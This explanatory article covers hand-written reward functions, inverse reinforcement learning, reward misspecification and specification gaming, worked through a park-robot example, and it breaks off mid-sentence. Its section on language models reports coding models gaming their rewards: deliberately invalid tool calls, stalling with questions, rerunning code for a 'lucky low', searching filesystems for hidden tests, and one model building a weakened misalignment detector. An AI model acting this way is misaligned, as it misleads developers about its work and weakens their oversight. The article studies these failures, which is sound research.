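# Hand-written reward functions and inverse reinforcement learning

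## What are rewards, policies and demonstrations?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward comes from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step the agent takes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the rule for chess as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Programs that trained on this reward alone, by playing against themselves, beat the best human players and the best earlier chess programs. Few tasks have a rule this short, and nobody has one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples that Rawat and Rust borrow from earlier work.

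In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an expert does the task, and an algorithm infers a reward function that would account for what the expert did. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes this as the inverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which takes a reward function and produces behaviour.

### A robot at a junction

A delivery robot at a junction in a park has to reach a depot. It can cut across a flower bed and arrive in two steps, or follow a path and arrive in three. The step that reaches the depot earns a reward of 10. The first step across the flower bed earns $-c$, where $c$ represents how much people care about the flowers. Every other step earns 0, and the task ends at the depot.

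The standard model of a task like this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (the junction, the middle of the bed, two points along the path, the depot) and a set of actions (at the junction, "bed" or "path"; everywhere else, "forward"). Its transition probabilities give the chance of landing in each state after each action. In the park they are all 0 or 1, though a robot with slippery wheels would need values in between. The last two parts are the reward function and a discount factor.

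"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to summarize everything in the past that affects the future, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. If people minded the second trampling of the bed more than the first, the state would have to include a count of past crossings as well as the robot's position.

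The discount factor, here 0.9, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. A reward of 10 is worth 10 on the first step, 9 on the second and 8.1 on the third, so the robot gets more by reaching it sooner.

| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower bed | $-c$ | 10 | – | $-c + 0.9 \times 10 = 9 - c$ |
| Path | 0 | 0 | 10 | $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$ |

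Suppose the people who use the park care about the flowers, and their true $c$ is 5. Then the bed route is worth 4 and the path is worth 8.1, so the robot should take the path.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, or a probability to every action in every state. (Economists use the same word for taxes and regulations, as Rawat and Rust warn their readers.) An optimal policy is one that collects the largest expected discounted total from wherever it starts. In symbols, write the MDP as $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$, for states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor. The value of following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is

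$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \,\big],$$

where $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on are the rewards for the first step, the second and the rest, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that can happen to an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$.

Write $V^*(s)$ for the largest value that any policy achieves from $s$. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward to expect from taking it now and acting optimally afterwards:

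$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

The equation is recursive, and we can solve it for the robot by starting at the depot and working backwards. One step short of the depot, on either route, the value is 10. Two steps short, on the path, it is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. So at the junction the Q-value of "path" is $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ and the Q-value of "bed" is $-c + 0.9 \times 10$. These match the figures in the table. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value in each state.

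Regret is how much less value a policy has than the best one, $V^*(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. A robot that crosses the bed when $c$ is 5 has a regret of $8.1 - 4 = 4.1$. A regret figure is meaningful only if the reward function is specified. With $c = 0$, the same crossing has no regret, and keeping to the path has a regret of 0.9.

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue against judging a policy by the number of states in which it chooses wrongly, because a mistake in a single state can ruin the task. The bed-crossing robot, for example, agrees with the best policy in three of the four states where it has to act, but its mistake in the fourth loses half the value. Arora and Doshi instead measure IRL by a regret of this kind, the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learner's, both under the expert's true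 reward.

### The objective, the written reward and the trained policy

An agent in training usually cannot work backwards from the depot, since it does not know the transition probabilities or where the rewards are. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of each Q-value and corrects it after every step. If the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, received reward $r$ and landed in $s'$, it moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ some fraction of the way towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. If the robot's estimates start at zero and each correction goes the whole way, which is harmless where nothing is random, the 10 spreads back one state per trip. The junction's estimate for "bed" is right after two crossings, and its estimate for "path" is right after three trips along the path. Rawat and Rust give the general conditions under which the estimates converge, and the important one is that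 the agent must keep trying every action in every state.

A real project has an intended objective as well as a reward function. The intended objective is what the people concerned want from the robot, whether or not anyone has written it down. In the park, they want parcels delivered to the depot and the flowers left alone. A designer then writes a reward function by hand. Suppose the designer thinks about deliveries but forgets the flowers. The written reward has $c = 0$, so driving through the flower bed is worth 9 and taking the path is worth 8.1. Training that optimises this reward perfectly produces a robot that drives over the tulips. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, makes the same distinction between the reward a designer specifies and the true objective behind it.

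Training can also fail to find the policy that earns the most written reward. Suppose $c = 0$ as before, and a robot never experiments and always picks the action with the highest estimate. If it happens to follow the path on its first three trips, its estimate for "path" rises to 8.1 while its estimate for the untried bed stays at zero, so it never leaves the path again. This is a mistake under the written reward but correct under the intended objective. Anyone who judged the reward function by watching this robot would approve it, even though a better-trained robot would go through the flower bed.

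*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* describes two limitations of a common test for learned rewards, which are reward functions that an algorithm has inferred from data. The test is to train a policy on the learned reward and look at how it behaves. If the policy behaves badly, the reward may not match what people prefer, or training may have failed to optimise it, and the test can't show which. Good behaviour is also limited evidence, because the same reward may encourage something very different in an environment slightly different from the one used for the test.

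We also put the park's objective into a single number $c$ for convenience. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that some tasks a person might have in mind don't correspond to any reward function over states and actions. We assume that the robot's task corresponds to one.

### Demonstrations and the inverse problem

A demonstration records the states an expert passed through while doing the task, in order, with the action taken in each. This sequence is called a trajectory. If a gardener steers the robot to the depot, the trajectory is (junction, path), (first point on the path, forward), (second point, forward). It contains no rewards. It also contains nothing about the middle of the flower bed, because the gardener never steered the robot there. A demonstration therefore covers only some of the states that a policy covers, which matters in practice because people have demonstrations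 rather than complete policies. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. Nobody can list what a good driver would do in every situation, but recordings of real drivers on entry ramps already exist.

In IRL, the learner is given an MDP without its reward function, which leaves $S$, $A$, $P$ and $\gamma$. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this an "environment". The learner is also given the expert's policy or, more often, a set of trajectories. It has to find an $R$ that makes this behaviour optimal, or at least explains it best.

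In the park, let the learner know about the 10 already and lack only $c$. The gardener took the path. If she chose the better route by her own lights, then 8.1 is at least as much as $9 - c$, and $c$ is at least 0.9. It might be 5, or it might be 500. (Stuart Russell had noticed this looseness by 1998, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out.)

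Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, introduced the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, presented at a 1998 conference on learning theory. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which gave the first methods for solving it.

One was scientific. Researchers were using reinforcement learning to model how animals and people learn, but they don't know an animal's reward function in advance. Lecture notes from McGill University (2024) give the standard examples, foraging bees and singing birds. Russell's references also include two studies of horses, one on the energy each gait uses and one on a mechanical trigger for the change from trot to gallop. Energy use and mechanical strain could each be a term in what a horse minimises, and researchers can only find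 out how much weight each term has by watching horses.

The other, practical reason was to build an agent that learns a task from an expert, which is called apprenticeship learning. Driving is the usual example. In *Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) observe that a driver balances many aims and that it may be hard to write down exactly how to trade one against another. In *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction published in The Gradient, Jordan Alexander asks readers to decide exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs, though most people can drive sensibly without having an answer.

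Economists had developed a similar approach earlier. Rawat and Rust trace work on "dynamic discrete choice" back to the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers in this field estimate people's preferences from the choices they make over time, also assuming that people maximise an expected reward. The field developed separately from inverse reinforcement learning, but the two now use very similar mathematics.

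### Copying the expert instead

A robot can be trained to imitate the gardener without using her reward function. The direct method is behaviour cloning, which Gammelli and colleagues describe as ordinary supervised learning, the kind that learns to label photographs from labelled examples. The designer collects pairs of states and expert actions, chooses a model such as a neural network and a loss that measures how far the model's actions are from the expert's, and adjusts the model to reduce the loss. The method does not have to assume that the expert is optimising anything.

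The best-known weakness of behavioral cloning is covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and the ones the agent meets when it acts. A small error takes the cloned policy slightly off the expert's route, where it has less data and makes a larger error, which takes it further off. This problem appeared early in ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van from human driving in the late 1980s. Good drivers stay near the middle of the road, so recordings of their driving contain no examples of getting back to it.

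One remedy for covariate shift, called DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what she would have done in the states the learner reached, adds her answers to the data and trains again. Gammelli and colleagues report that it has worked very well across a wide range of tasks, so covariate shift is not a decisive argument against copying. However, DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training.

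Ng and Russell give a different argument for the reward, calling the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". It is more succinct in a park with a thousand junctions, for example, because a policy needs a thousand entries while the reward function is still 10 for arriving and $-c$ for each trampled bed.

A more important advantage of knowing the reward is that it transfers to new situations. Suppose repairs turn the path into a detour of ten steps. The path is now worth $0.9^9 \times 10$, or about 3.9, and the bed is still worth 4. A robot that knows $c = 5$ recalculates and crosses the bed, which is now slightly better by the people's own reward. A robot that copied the gardener takes the detour, because it only learned to choose the path at that junction. Gammelli and colleagues make the same point with a car crossing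 a city. Copying an expert's right turn doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited, whereas a preference for fast roads with few stop signs applies anywhere.

Rawat and Rust describe a case of this kind from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars at some of the highest rates in the world, and the rates have varied so little that economists could not tell from records of past behaviour how buyers would respond to a cut. They instead estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other taxes. Their model predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would raise total revenue from cars, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and leave most citizens better off. This is a prediction, not an observed result, but a model that only copied past behaviour could not have made it.

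Arora and Doshi, following Russell, go further, arguing that even slight changes in the environment are likely to make a learned policy unusable. The park example suggests that this is too strong. With $c = 5$, the gardener's choice stays correct for every detour up to nine steps, so the robot that copies it stays correct too. The advantage of learning a reward also depends on inferring the right one. A learner that settled on $c = 1$ would have explained the gardener's demonstration perfectly. But if the path grows from three steps to four, its value falls to about 7.3. That learner values the route across the bed at 8, so it drives over the flowers, while the copying robot stays on the path.

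## Why does a hand-written reward miss what its author wanted?

The designer in the park example made the simplest mistake, which was to leave the flowers out of the reward function. Anything left out has a weight of zero, so the agent will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in something the function does include. The robot therefore crosses the flower bed to gain 0.9, even though people lose 5.

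Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied a less obvious omission in a simulated epidemic based on data from Austin, Texas. Each day, an agent chose whether to raise, lower or keep the level of social distancing rules. The intended objective balanced health, economic and political consequences, but the written reward left out the political ones. A larger neural network learned to impose strict rules earlier than a smaller one did, while few patients were in intensive care. This earned a high reward because it kept both illness and restrictions low on average. But the reward did not account for the unrest a government may face if it restricts a city with no visible outbreak.

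A designer who remembers the flowers still has to choose the penalty $c$ for crossing them. With $c = 0.5$, the route through the bed is worth 8.5 and the path 8.1, so the robot still crosses the flowers. Any value above 0.9 makes it take the path. Choosing a suitable penalty is easy at one junction, but the designer of a driving reward has to weigh progress, collisions, fuel, comfort and the law against each other, and published driving rewards have gotten these weights badly wrong.

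In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. They examined ten closely and could estimate a trip's total reward for nine of those. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher total to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that never leaves its parking space.

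The other two failed a finer test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward function gives 100 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −10 for a trip that ends in a crash. The order is right. But a car that completes a fraction $p$ of its trips earns $100p - 10(1-p)$ on average, which is more than 0 as soon as $p$ exceeds 1/11. Under this reward, driving beats staying parked even for a car that crashes on nine trips out of ten. Knox and colleagues worked out the break-even point for each of the nine and converted it to kilometres per collision. None of them demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk American of 16 or 17. Under the strictest, driving still paid for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, which nobody should judge by road safety standards.)

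One argument for small collision penalties is that if the penalty is too large, an unskilled agent may correctly learn not to drive at all, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving gets better. That seems logically right to me, though the designer still has to find the true value.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that autonomous driving researchers still give too little attention to reward design.

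### Stand-ins and progress bonuses

Designers often can't measure what matters, so they reward something measurable that usually goes with it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence gives the classic example of a vacuum robot rewarded for the dirt it picks up. The robot earns the most reward by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Rewarding it for a clean floor instead would remove that incentive.

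*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was trained to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking raises that face, but so does turning the block upside down, which is much easier, and the agent learned to do that. The measure works whenever the red block is the right way up, and its designers presumably didn't consider other orientations.

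A reward that arrives only at the end of a task causes another problem. An agent that never reaches the depot by chance never receives the 10, so it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. In 1998 researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning the reward whenever the circle took it towards the goal.

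Most players of the boat-racing game CoastRunners want to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained with those points as its reward. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored about 20% higher than human players.

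A bonus can also make the park robot fail. Suppose it can move backwards as well as forwards, and gets a reward of 4 for every step forward along the path and nothing for a step back. Going straight to the depot is worth $4 + 0.9 \times 4 + 0.9^2 \times 14$, or about 18.9. Going to the second point on the path and then stepping back and forward forever is worth about 23, so the robot never delivers the parcel.

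One kind of bonus, potential shaping, provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but designers of driving rewards have mostly ignored it. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed, and none of the eight that they examined closely discussed such a guarantee. Some of the rewards encouraged the car to stay near the middle of its lane, and one penalised lane changes. Keeping to the lane is usually sensible, but the car may need to move away from a pedestrian who behaves unpredictably at the roadside.

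### Rewards that work only where their authors tested them

Suppose the designer who wrote $c = 0$ tests the robot beside a wider flower bed, which takes four steps to cross. Crossing is now worth $0.9^3 \times 10$, or about 7.3, and the path is still worth 8.1, so the robot keeps off the flowers. The designer sees nothing wrong until the robot meets a narrow bed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as the usual situation. A designer checks that the reward works in the training scenarios that come to mind, and later the agent encounters a new type of terrain.

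A reward's author relies on some assumptions that nobody would think to write down. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's physics allowed.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how often people with training in the field make such errors. They gave 30 of them, mostly PhD students, an hour with a small grid game. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The goal is to maximize the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry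 and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added further rewards.

Booth and colleagues then calculated a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well at the real goal. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the participants had a reward that passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 47% did.

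The participants thought aloud as they worked, which revealed a common cause. Most of them (83%) rated how good each condition was in itself. One gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. These are sensible ratings, but an agent adds up its rewards over time, and this one can collect 0.3 on every step by staying at the water. A trip to food nine steps away brings roughly nine steps at 0.3, ten steps of eating at 1 before thirst returns, and nine steps back at −1. That averages about 0.13 a step, so the agent never eats.

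Trial and error does not reliably catch these mistakes, and it adds another, because the designer tunes the reward to a particular learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the same game. They ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real goal, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings correlated at only 0.07. Yet most people design rewards by trial and error. It was the method behind all eight driving papers whose authors told Knox and colleagues about their process, and 92% of the 24 practitioners Booth and colleagues surveyed had used it for their latest reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) also cites systems in which language models design the reward, such as RF-Agent and REvolve.

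The grid game is a single toy problem, and a team with months to work would check its reward more thoroughly than a student with an hour. But rewards for real tasks need far more than four numbers, and there is rarely a known correct answer to check them against.

### What changes when the agent gets better

A flawed reward may do little harm while the agent is too weak to exploit it. Pan and colleagues tested this with nine flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them on the intended one, varying the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks usually earned more of the written reward, but in five of the nine cases they earned less of the intended one. In four of those five, the drop was sudden.

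One of the sudden drops happened where cars join a highway from a ramp. The intended objective was a short average commute, but the written reward was high average speed. Small networks steered the joining cars into the traffic, which slowed the cars behind them a little. Larger networks stopped the joining cars on the ramp. The cars on the highway, which were far more numerous, then never had to slow down, so the average speed rose while the passengers on the ramp waited. Someone who had tested only small networks would have concluded that the reward worked.

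The type of error seems to matter. Wrong weights did damage in one case out of four, whereas replacing or omitting a quantity did damage in three out of four. The ninth reward, which measured speed only near the ramp, also did damage. But the sample is small, and the researchers chose the errors themselves. A larger network also doesn't always make things worse. In one version of Riverraid, the written reward was for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the larger networks, which flew better, also scored more points in the ordinary game.

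In the insulin case, whether the reward failed depends on whose objective counts as the intended one. The written reward was for low medical risk, and larger networks lowered that risk, but they used so much insulin that treatment cost more even after subtracting the savings from the emergency visits it prevented. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they take the view of a patient who is short of money. A patient with good insurance might well prefer the larger network.

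Checking that the written reward rises and falls with the intended one is not enough to prevent this. Pan and colleagues measured that correlation in four settings, and it was positive in all except the highway case with average speed, but agents still exploited rewards with a clear positive correlation. Bad policies were also hard to detect after training. The researchers built detectors that compared the actions of each new policy with those of a trusted one, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

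### Language models and rewards based on tests

Developers often train coding models with a hand-written reward for passing a set of software tests. Passing the tests is a stand-in for writing code that does what the user wants.

Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer* describes two exploits by Composer, a coding model that the company trains on its interactions with users. Composer has to call tools, to read files for example, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it would probably fail. If success earns 1 and failure −1, an attempt with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns 0 because the example is discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Another part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and Composer learned to put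 off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written.

Anthropic found a different exploit in its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the company's report on the model, the model reran unchanged code to try to get a better measurement. Its notes included the line "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low".

These habits may spread to other tasks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports on an Anthropic study of a model that learned to exploit its rewards. When asked to build a tool for detecting misaligned models, it produced a weakened one. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not in programming. Blocking every exploit is difficult, so Anthropic also tried telling the model during training that exploiting the reward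 was allowed.

It is harder to establish how much of this behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways at once. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version with extra reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. The comparison covers only one family of models under one test procedure, so it suggests but does not establish that reinforcement learning increases this behaviour.

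### When is a stand-in safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for a guarantee. They wanted to know when a policy that improves by the written reward can never get worse by the intended one. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected discounted totals of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The two are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

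$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A written reward is hackable if it ranks some pair of behaviors in the opposite order from the true reward, and unhackable otherwise. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable reward may ignore some distinctions that people care about. Suppose a robot can clean any selection of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, with nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms, which the owner would prefer.

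Most of this tolerance disappears once policies can be random. Suppose the park has a lawn as a third route, also two steps long, and crossing it carries a true penalty of 3. The true values are then 8.1 for the path, 6 for the lawn and 4 for the bed. If the designer writes a penalty of 5 for driving on anything green, the lawn and the bed are each worth 4 under the written reward. This reward is unhackable if the robot always takes the same route, since it only turns the preference for the lawn over the bed into a tie. But a robot that takes the path 20% of the time and the bed 80% of the time has a value of 4.82 under both rewards. That is better than always crossing the lawn by the written reward (4) and worse by the true one (6).

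The general result follows from the way a policy's value depends on its behaviour. Let $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a).$$

We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are these counts, and each reward function as a direction in which value increases. If two rewards point in different directions, ignoring differences that no policy can affect, some small change in behaviour raises the value under one and lowers it under the other, and the set of all random policies allows such a change. Skalse and colleagues use this to prove that two reward functions are unhackable on this set only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

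Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction. But if a set is finite and contains at least two policies with different visit counts, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The deterministic policies of a finite MDP form such a set. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to the minimum of two policies, the best one for the current reward and a reference policy.

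A reward that is hackable in the theorem's sense need not lead to any actual hacking. In the park with the lawn, the written reward is hackable, but the best policy under it is to take the path, which is also best for the people, so a robot that trained to the end would do no harm. Skalse and colleagues make the general point themselves and call their definition arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it clearly too restrictive. It instead starts from a written reward that correlates with the true one under the behaviour of a reference policy, and defines hacking as optimising that written reward and ending up with a lower true reward than the reference policy's. This definition fits the highway and the boat race better, but a designer needs a reasonable reference policy to apply it.

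### Objectives that no reward on single steps can express

The designer in all these cases had a correct reward function to find. Some objectives have none, at least for a fixed description of the states. Suppose the robot passes two junctions in a row and turns left or right at each. The gardeners want to spread the wear, so they accept left then right, or right then left, but never the same side twice. The robot's state contains only its position. Write $L_1, R_1, L_2, R_2$ for the discounted rewards of the four turns. To make both acceptable routes optimal, we need

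$$L_1 + R_2 = R_1 + L_2 = M,$$

where $M$ is the highest total available. The totals of the unacceptable routes, $L_1 + L_2$ and $R_1 + R_2$, then add up to $2M$. Neither can exceed $M$, so both equal $M$, and the unacceptable routes are optimal too.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* contains an example of this form and a more natural one, the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that, for a given task and finite environment, either constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists. Another result matters for robots that work in more than one place, because it shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward suits all of them.

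The main reply is that these examples depend on what the state includes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that the examples define preferences in terms of a state space fixed in advance, and that one of them requires two policies to differ in value when they differ only in a state neither ever reaches. The gardeners' problem disappears if the robot's state at the second junction records its first turn, since the designer can then reward a turn to the other side. However, this enlarges the state space, which makes learning slower. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) instead uses several reward functions at once, and proves that this can characterise any set of deterministic policies. The gardeners could, for instance, count left turns and right turns separately and require at least one of each.

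This limit probably causes fewer failures than the ordinary mistakes do. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function can make any single desired behaviour optimal. Most designers would be content with one good policy. The limit matters when they want several policies to count as equally good, or want a particular ranking of the rest.

### Was it the reward or the training?

Some failures that seem to come from a bad reward come from bad training. A robot with a good reward may still cross the flower bed because it has never tried the path. To tell the two causes apart, Knox and colleagues suggest changing the robot's trajectory just enough to remove the unwanted behaviour, then comparing the total written reward of both versions. If the unwanted version scores higher, the reward is at fault. In the park, crossing the bed scores higher than taking the path when $c = 0$, so the designer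 should fix the reward. When $c = 5$, crossing the bed does not score higher, so the designer should look at the training. The CoastRunners reward fails the same test, since circling in the lagoon scored more than finishing the race.

In a small environment, a designer can also calculate the best policy exactly, which rules out poor learning. Booth and colleagues judged their participants' rewards this way. Nobody can do this for a car or a language model, but a reader can still compare two trajectories if researchers publish enough detail. Of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, eight used shaped rewards, and only three of those reported the total reward their agents earned. For the other five, a reader can't tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from the learning.

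A failure can also come from generalisation, when an agent carries a habit into a situation where it no longer earns reward. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading coding models unseen problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find them anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the storage files behind that history, and then the whole filesystem for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. These searches earned no reward, so the reward in that environment did not cause them. Gui argues that the models had picked up the habit in earlier training environments where answers did leak. If so, the original fault was a reward for passing tests by any means, and correcting it afterwards would not by itself remove the habit. This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred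 from the behaviour of finished models.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on small grid games in which the visible reward differs from a hidden safety objective. Without training on the games, the models earned high visible rewards but did poorly on the hidden objective. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the game, so good behaviour can also be misleading.

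A designer can also check a reward before training anything on it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between sets of trajectories. Poor training can't distort this measure, but it becomes unreliable if the stated preferences don't match the person's real ones. It also covers only the trajectories that somebody thought to include, so it can miss unexpected failures such as a burning boat circling a lagoon, which few people would have included before 2016.

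## Why can a tiny change in reward transform behaviour while a large one changes nothing?

Suppose the designer in the park remembers the flowers and writes a penalty of 0.89 for crossing them. The bed route is then worth 8.11 and the path 8.10, so the robot drives over the flowers on every trip. With a penalty of 0.91, the bed route is worth 8.09, so the robot always takes the path. Raising the penalty from 0.91 to 5,000 does not change its behaviour.

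### Where the jump comes from

The reward determines the Q-values, the Q-values determine which actions are best in each state, and the policy picks from those actions. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that a small change in the reward changes the Q-values only slightly, and that the effect can become large only when the agent picks an action.

To see why the Q-values behave well, let $e$ be the largest change in the reward for any step, and $D$ the largest change that results in any Q-value. In the recursive equation for $Q^*$, the reward term changes by at most $e$ and the discounted term after it by at most $\gamma D$, since no Q-value changes by more than $D$. So

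$$D \le e + \gamma D, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad D \le \frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, a change in the reward changes Q-values by at most ten times as much. In the park they change less, because the robot receives the penalty only once. Raising the penalty from 0.89 to 0.91 lowers the Q-value of "bed" by 0.02.

The robot picks the action with the largest Q-value. If that action leads by a margin $g$, a reward change of at most $e$ per step can lower its Q-value by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$ and raise a rival's by as much, so the choice stays the same as long as $e$ is below $g(1-\gamma)/2$. With $c = 5$, the path leads by 4.1, so no change smaller than 0.205 per step can make the robot switch. With $c = 0.91$, it leads by 0.01, and the robot is guaranteed not to switch only if the change is below 0.0005 per step.

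At an exact tie the guarantee covers nothing, and Xu proves that a jump is then always possible. The proof runs backwards. Start from a reward under which two actions tie, add a small amount $\delta$ to the Q-value of one of them, and leave every other Q-value alone. Then ask which reward function would produce these new Q-values. The recursive equation for $Q^*$ gives the answer directly:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

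Each reward computed this way differs from the old one by at most $(1+\gamma)\delta$, because the first term changes by at most $\delta$ and the second by at most $\gamma\delta$. Since $\delta$ can be as small as we like, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make either of the tied actions the only best one. Tossing a coin between tied actions doesn't prevent this sudden change in behaviour either. At $c = 0.9$, a robot that tosses a coin crosses the bed on half its trips, but the slightest change in reward can make it cross on every trip or on none.

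A tiny change in reward can remove tied actions from the set of optimal ones, but it cannot make a clearly worse action optimal.

How much this matters depends on how common ties are. In the park the designer would have to write almost exactly 0.9, which is unlikely. Xu argues that ties are routine for language models, because a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one makes no distinction between the many ways of reaching the correct answer. (That is strictly true only of answers of equal length. Under the discounting that Xu's theorems assume, a short correct answer is worth a little more than a long one, just as the shorter route is in the park when $c = 0$.)

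Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, accept that jumps occur but describe them as sparse, with behaviour changing smoothly in between. They say they have not met the contrived exceptions in practice. Their agents have to handle a whole family of reward functions, which would be hopeless if similar rewards usually called for unrelated policies. They make the observation in passing and did not measure it, but it fits the park, where $c$ can take any value from zero upwards and behaviour jumps only at 0.9.

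### Smoothing the jump with randomness

A designer can remove the jump by paying the agent to be a little unpredictable. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus at every step, equal to a number $\alpha$ times the entropy of the policy in that state, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The best policy then no longer puts everything on the largest Q-value. It takes each action with probability

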